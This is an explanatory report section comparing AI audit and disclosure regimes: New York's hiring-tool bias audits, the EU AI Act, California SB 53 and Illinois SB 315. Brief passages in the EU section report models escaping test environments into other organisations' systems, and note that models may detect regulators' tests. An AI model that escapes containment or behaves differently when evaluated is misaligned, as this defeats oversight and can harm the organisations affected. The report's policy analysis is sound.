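| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each employer selects one group at less than half the rate of the other, and both may publish the perfect pooled score. The arithmetic is correct, and the software may be identical at both companies. The employers differ in how they use it, for instance in which jobs they fill or how high they set the passing score.

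For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. The city keeps no central collection, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but the researchers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that had posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses.

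Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no standards for such data. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will give every large group a ratio near 1, whether or not the tool is fair, so the report is not evidence that anyone examined the tool's decisions. Another report based only on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green.

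Auditors also interpreted the formula in different ways. Because it divides by the highest rate, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to disagreements about which groups can serve as the comparison.

The largest problem Gerchick and colleagues found was missing data on applicants' race and sex. Many people don't state these on an application, and New York City forbids auditors to guess. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. To estimate the possible effect, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratio each group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants succeeded and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection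 rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

In the city's own example, which has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race, the possible range of impact ratios is wide. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, or 26.6%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

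The researchers acknowledge that those are extreme cases. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed the unidentified applicants had the same group proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. An employer that publishes 0.84 therefore can't rule out a true ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

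### Employers with no audit to show

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as a job applicant might. The search took place in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice that they use such a tool |
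|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study doesn't establish that the employers for which the students found no audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. Some may not have been using hiring software, or may have been using it in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have posted an audit that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

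The law's definition makes the problem worse, because it covers software only if the output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and CV 30% each, needs an audit, but a company that uses the same software and gives the score 30% and the interview 40% doesn't. Employers decide for themselves whether their use fits the definition, and applicants can't see the weights. Of the 26 employers that replied to the research team, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

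One of the employers that replied had stopped using its software for jobs in the city to comply with the law, though it still used the software elsewhere. The law therefore changed this employer's behaviour without producing a document.

A blank on a voluntary model card is also hard to interpret, but in New York there is direct testimony that some employers withheld their results. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the audits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

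The published results are consistent with this kind of selection. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas people in the industry told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. In the later and larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two collections may not conflict, because a single audit can report 23 ratios, so a small share of low ones may be spread over many audits. But employers clearly do publish some bad results.

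An employer's lawyers may have good reason to advise silence. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 increased the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $250,000. Silence would be cheaper unless the employer thought it had at least a 46% chance of paying the full fine.

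### What the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints from the public. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff tested this system by calling the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

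Even a perfect helpline would have received few calls. To complain, an applicant has to know that software assessed the application, that the employer relied on its output enough for the law to apply, and that no audit exists. Employers are supposed to disclose their use of the software in a notice, but few posted one, and only people inside the company know how much the output counted.

The city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The department did not use its workbook for such investigations or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both. It took the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by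 Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review could not identify employers that had failed to publish one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It would not research why so few people complained or set up a process to look for violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Their firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's.

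Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), written for companies the department might investigate, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

Independent auditors did much of the auditing in New York, so companies' self-assessment doesn't fully explain the law's failure. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law puts every duty on the employer, which usually rents the software and can't inspect how it works. The law also exempts software whose weights a person has set by hand, even if that person chose them to discriminate.

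### The European Union: self-assessment and a power to look

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, along with systems used in areas such as education, credit and policing. The Act's main check on such systems is the conformity assessment, which Cen and Alur describe as a mix of internal and third-party audits. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. It compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, confirms that its development process matches the documentation, and signs a declaration. Outside bodies have a role in assessing some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which already needed outside approval under other laws.

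For a hiring tool, the EU requires far more documentation than New York does, but it doesn't require an outsider to check it before sale. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards, and a provider that gives them incorrect or misleading information can be fined. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. There is therefore no record of self-assessments yet to compare with New York's audits.

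Although the EU accepts self-assessment in some cases, its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that no auditor may serve the same company for more than ten consecutive years.

The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied to new models since August 2025. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code introduces two main documents besides the public summary of training data.

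The first is the Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's design, its training process and data, the computing power and energy used, and how the company distributes it. Its content resembles that of a detailed model card, but the public has no right to see it. Companies that build on the model receive some of the information, and the EU's AI Office can ask for the rest.

The second document, a safety and security report, applies only to the most capable models. In it, the company explains which severe risks it considered, how it tested for them, what safeguards it added and why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends the report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found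 none.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to look beyond the documents by demanding information, evaluating a model itself or appointing experts to do so, and requiring access through an interface or to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information or refusing access. In principle, the Commission could check all five assumptions except perhaps the last, since a model may detect a regulator's test as readily as anyone else's.

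The first serious use of these powers may involve the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model once it is on sale but not the dangerous experiments done beforehand, during which these incidents happened.

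### California: penalties for false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a transparency report in which they summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part.

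The law relies on penalties and doesn't require anyone outside the company to check these documents. A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

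This is stronger than anything that applies to an ordinary model card, and it directly addresses the second assumption, that the developer reported fully and truly. But it guards against false reporting much better than against incomplete reporting. A company that never ran a test has no result to misstate, and one that ran it but summarised the outcome vaguely is also fairly safe. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2", which METR criticised, would be hard to call false because it matched the company's central estimate.

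Liability may even encourage vagueness, because a precise claim such as "The model refused 99% of 1,000 requests" is easier to disprove than "We tested the model extensively." The law's content requirements encourage precision, but only as far as the state insists on detail.

The $1 million penalty is also small for the companies concerned, at 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold and far less for the leading ones. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would cost that smallest company at least $15 million. But a public finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine, especially if it was selling shares.

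Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore face the same difficulty as with METR's redacted review, but the state can later use the full text in court, so the company can't count on it staying secret.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning behind the law. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. It also gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims, and uses what it learns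 to write better rules. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California emergency office, which receives reports of serious AI incidents under the law.

They present SB 53 as a first step, and say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Much of the "verify" half of the design is therefore not yet in place, though the "trust" half is.

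### Illinois, and who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frameworks and transparency reports much like California's, and adds an annual independent audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the act also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. The coalition offered input on the bill's wording, so it isn't a neutral judge of the act.

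The audit mainly affects the first two assumptions. Someone outside the company will have to examine whether it ran the tests its framework promises and whether its reports match the results. The value of this depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who reads only finished reports could confirm that the paperwork is complete, while one who can search test records and question staff could find the kind of transcript that lay unread in Anthropic's files for months. Both audits would be annual and independent, but they would rank far apart on the scale of assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

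Auditors also vary in how independent they are. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, who are hired by the audited organisation, from third-party auditors, who are not. New York's auditors are external by that definition, though lawmakers often call such auditors "third-party". An auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even without owning shares in the client. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that graded tools against various standards, sometimes with demographic data missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on any of those standards. Readers can't tell whether clients with worse results simply didn't publish them.

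Financial auditors face the same temptation, but other institutions limit it. In the United States, a public board inspects the auditors. The Transparency Coalition also points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. The threat of such a collapse works only if people eventually discover which audits were wrong. Investors found out about Enron when it ran out of money, but a biased hiring tool or an undertested model may never fail so visibly.

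New York has no list of approved auditors, and Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. California is trying to settle who qualifies before it requires audits. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

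A register could exclude plainly unqualified firms and let clients and readers check an auditor's name, but it won't improve weak methods. Even an auditor with impeccable credentials would have got a ratio of 1.0 by pooling the data of employers A and B. A register also carries a risk if California defines "AI audit" broadly, because academics and journalists might then need to register before testing a company's product without its permission. They have found many of the problems that official audits missed.

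### Whether to start with documents

The first argument for documents is that they save time and money. METR spent roughly 1,100 working hours on one question about one company. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that compares a detailed model card with five AI and privacy laws in under two minutes, for about $3. In a trial, 12 practitioners took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the card. The tool's scores for violations agreed reasonably well with experts' scores (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect). A regulator could use such a tool to screen every card it received, and a small developer without lawyers could use it to spot a problem before release.

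But the tool relies on the developer's description of a system, so it would not detect a false claim that the developer had tested for bias. Such screening is useful for picking out documents that deserve closer review, provided somebody then reviews them.

The argument about learning matters more, because it is the main reason for accepting documents before anyone knows how to audit properly. New York's experience casts doubt on it. Local Law 144 was supposed to reveal how hiring tools treat different groups, so that applicants could choose where to apply and vendors would compete to be fair. After the first months, Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Published results are no use as evidence if the worst ones are the most likely to be missing and nobody knows how many are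 missing.

New York's experience taught people how to write a better law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and rules that preserve old versions. They had seen employers replace one year's audit with the next at the same web address, erasing evidence of any changes. None of these measures is expensive. Researchers could suggest them only because the law had forced employers to publish some audits, including the ones based on random numbers.

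SB 53 and SB 315 should also avoid New York's worst problem, which is that only the employer knows whether Local Law 144 covers its hiring tool, because coverage depends on how much weight a manager gives the tool's score. SB 53 applies to companies based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their models. Only a handful of well-known companies qualify, so a missing report would be obvious within days. California also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, and these employees know far more than a rejected job applicant does.

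The other faults could easily recur. A state lawyer who receives a 300-page report on biological weapons tests is no better equipped to assess it than the New York officials who found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. An auditor that a developer hires and can replace will be under the same pressure as one hired by an employer. A company with an embarrassing result still has to weigh a modest fine for withholding it against the lawsuit or lost customer that disclosing it could bring.

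New York's law became a formality because the city hardly examined the documents it received, rather than because it asked for documents. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations by reading the same 32 companies' published audits more carefully, without a new law or access to anybody's software. California and the EU could do the same with the reports they already receive, and unlike job applicants, they can demand the records behind them.
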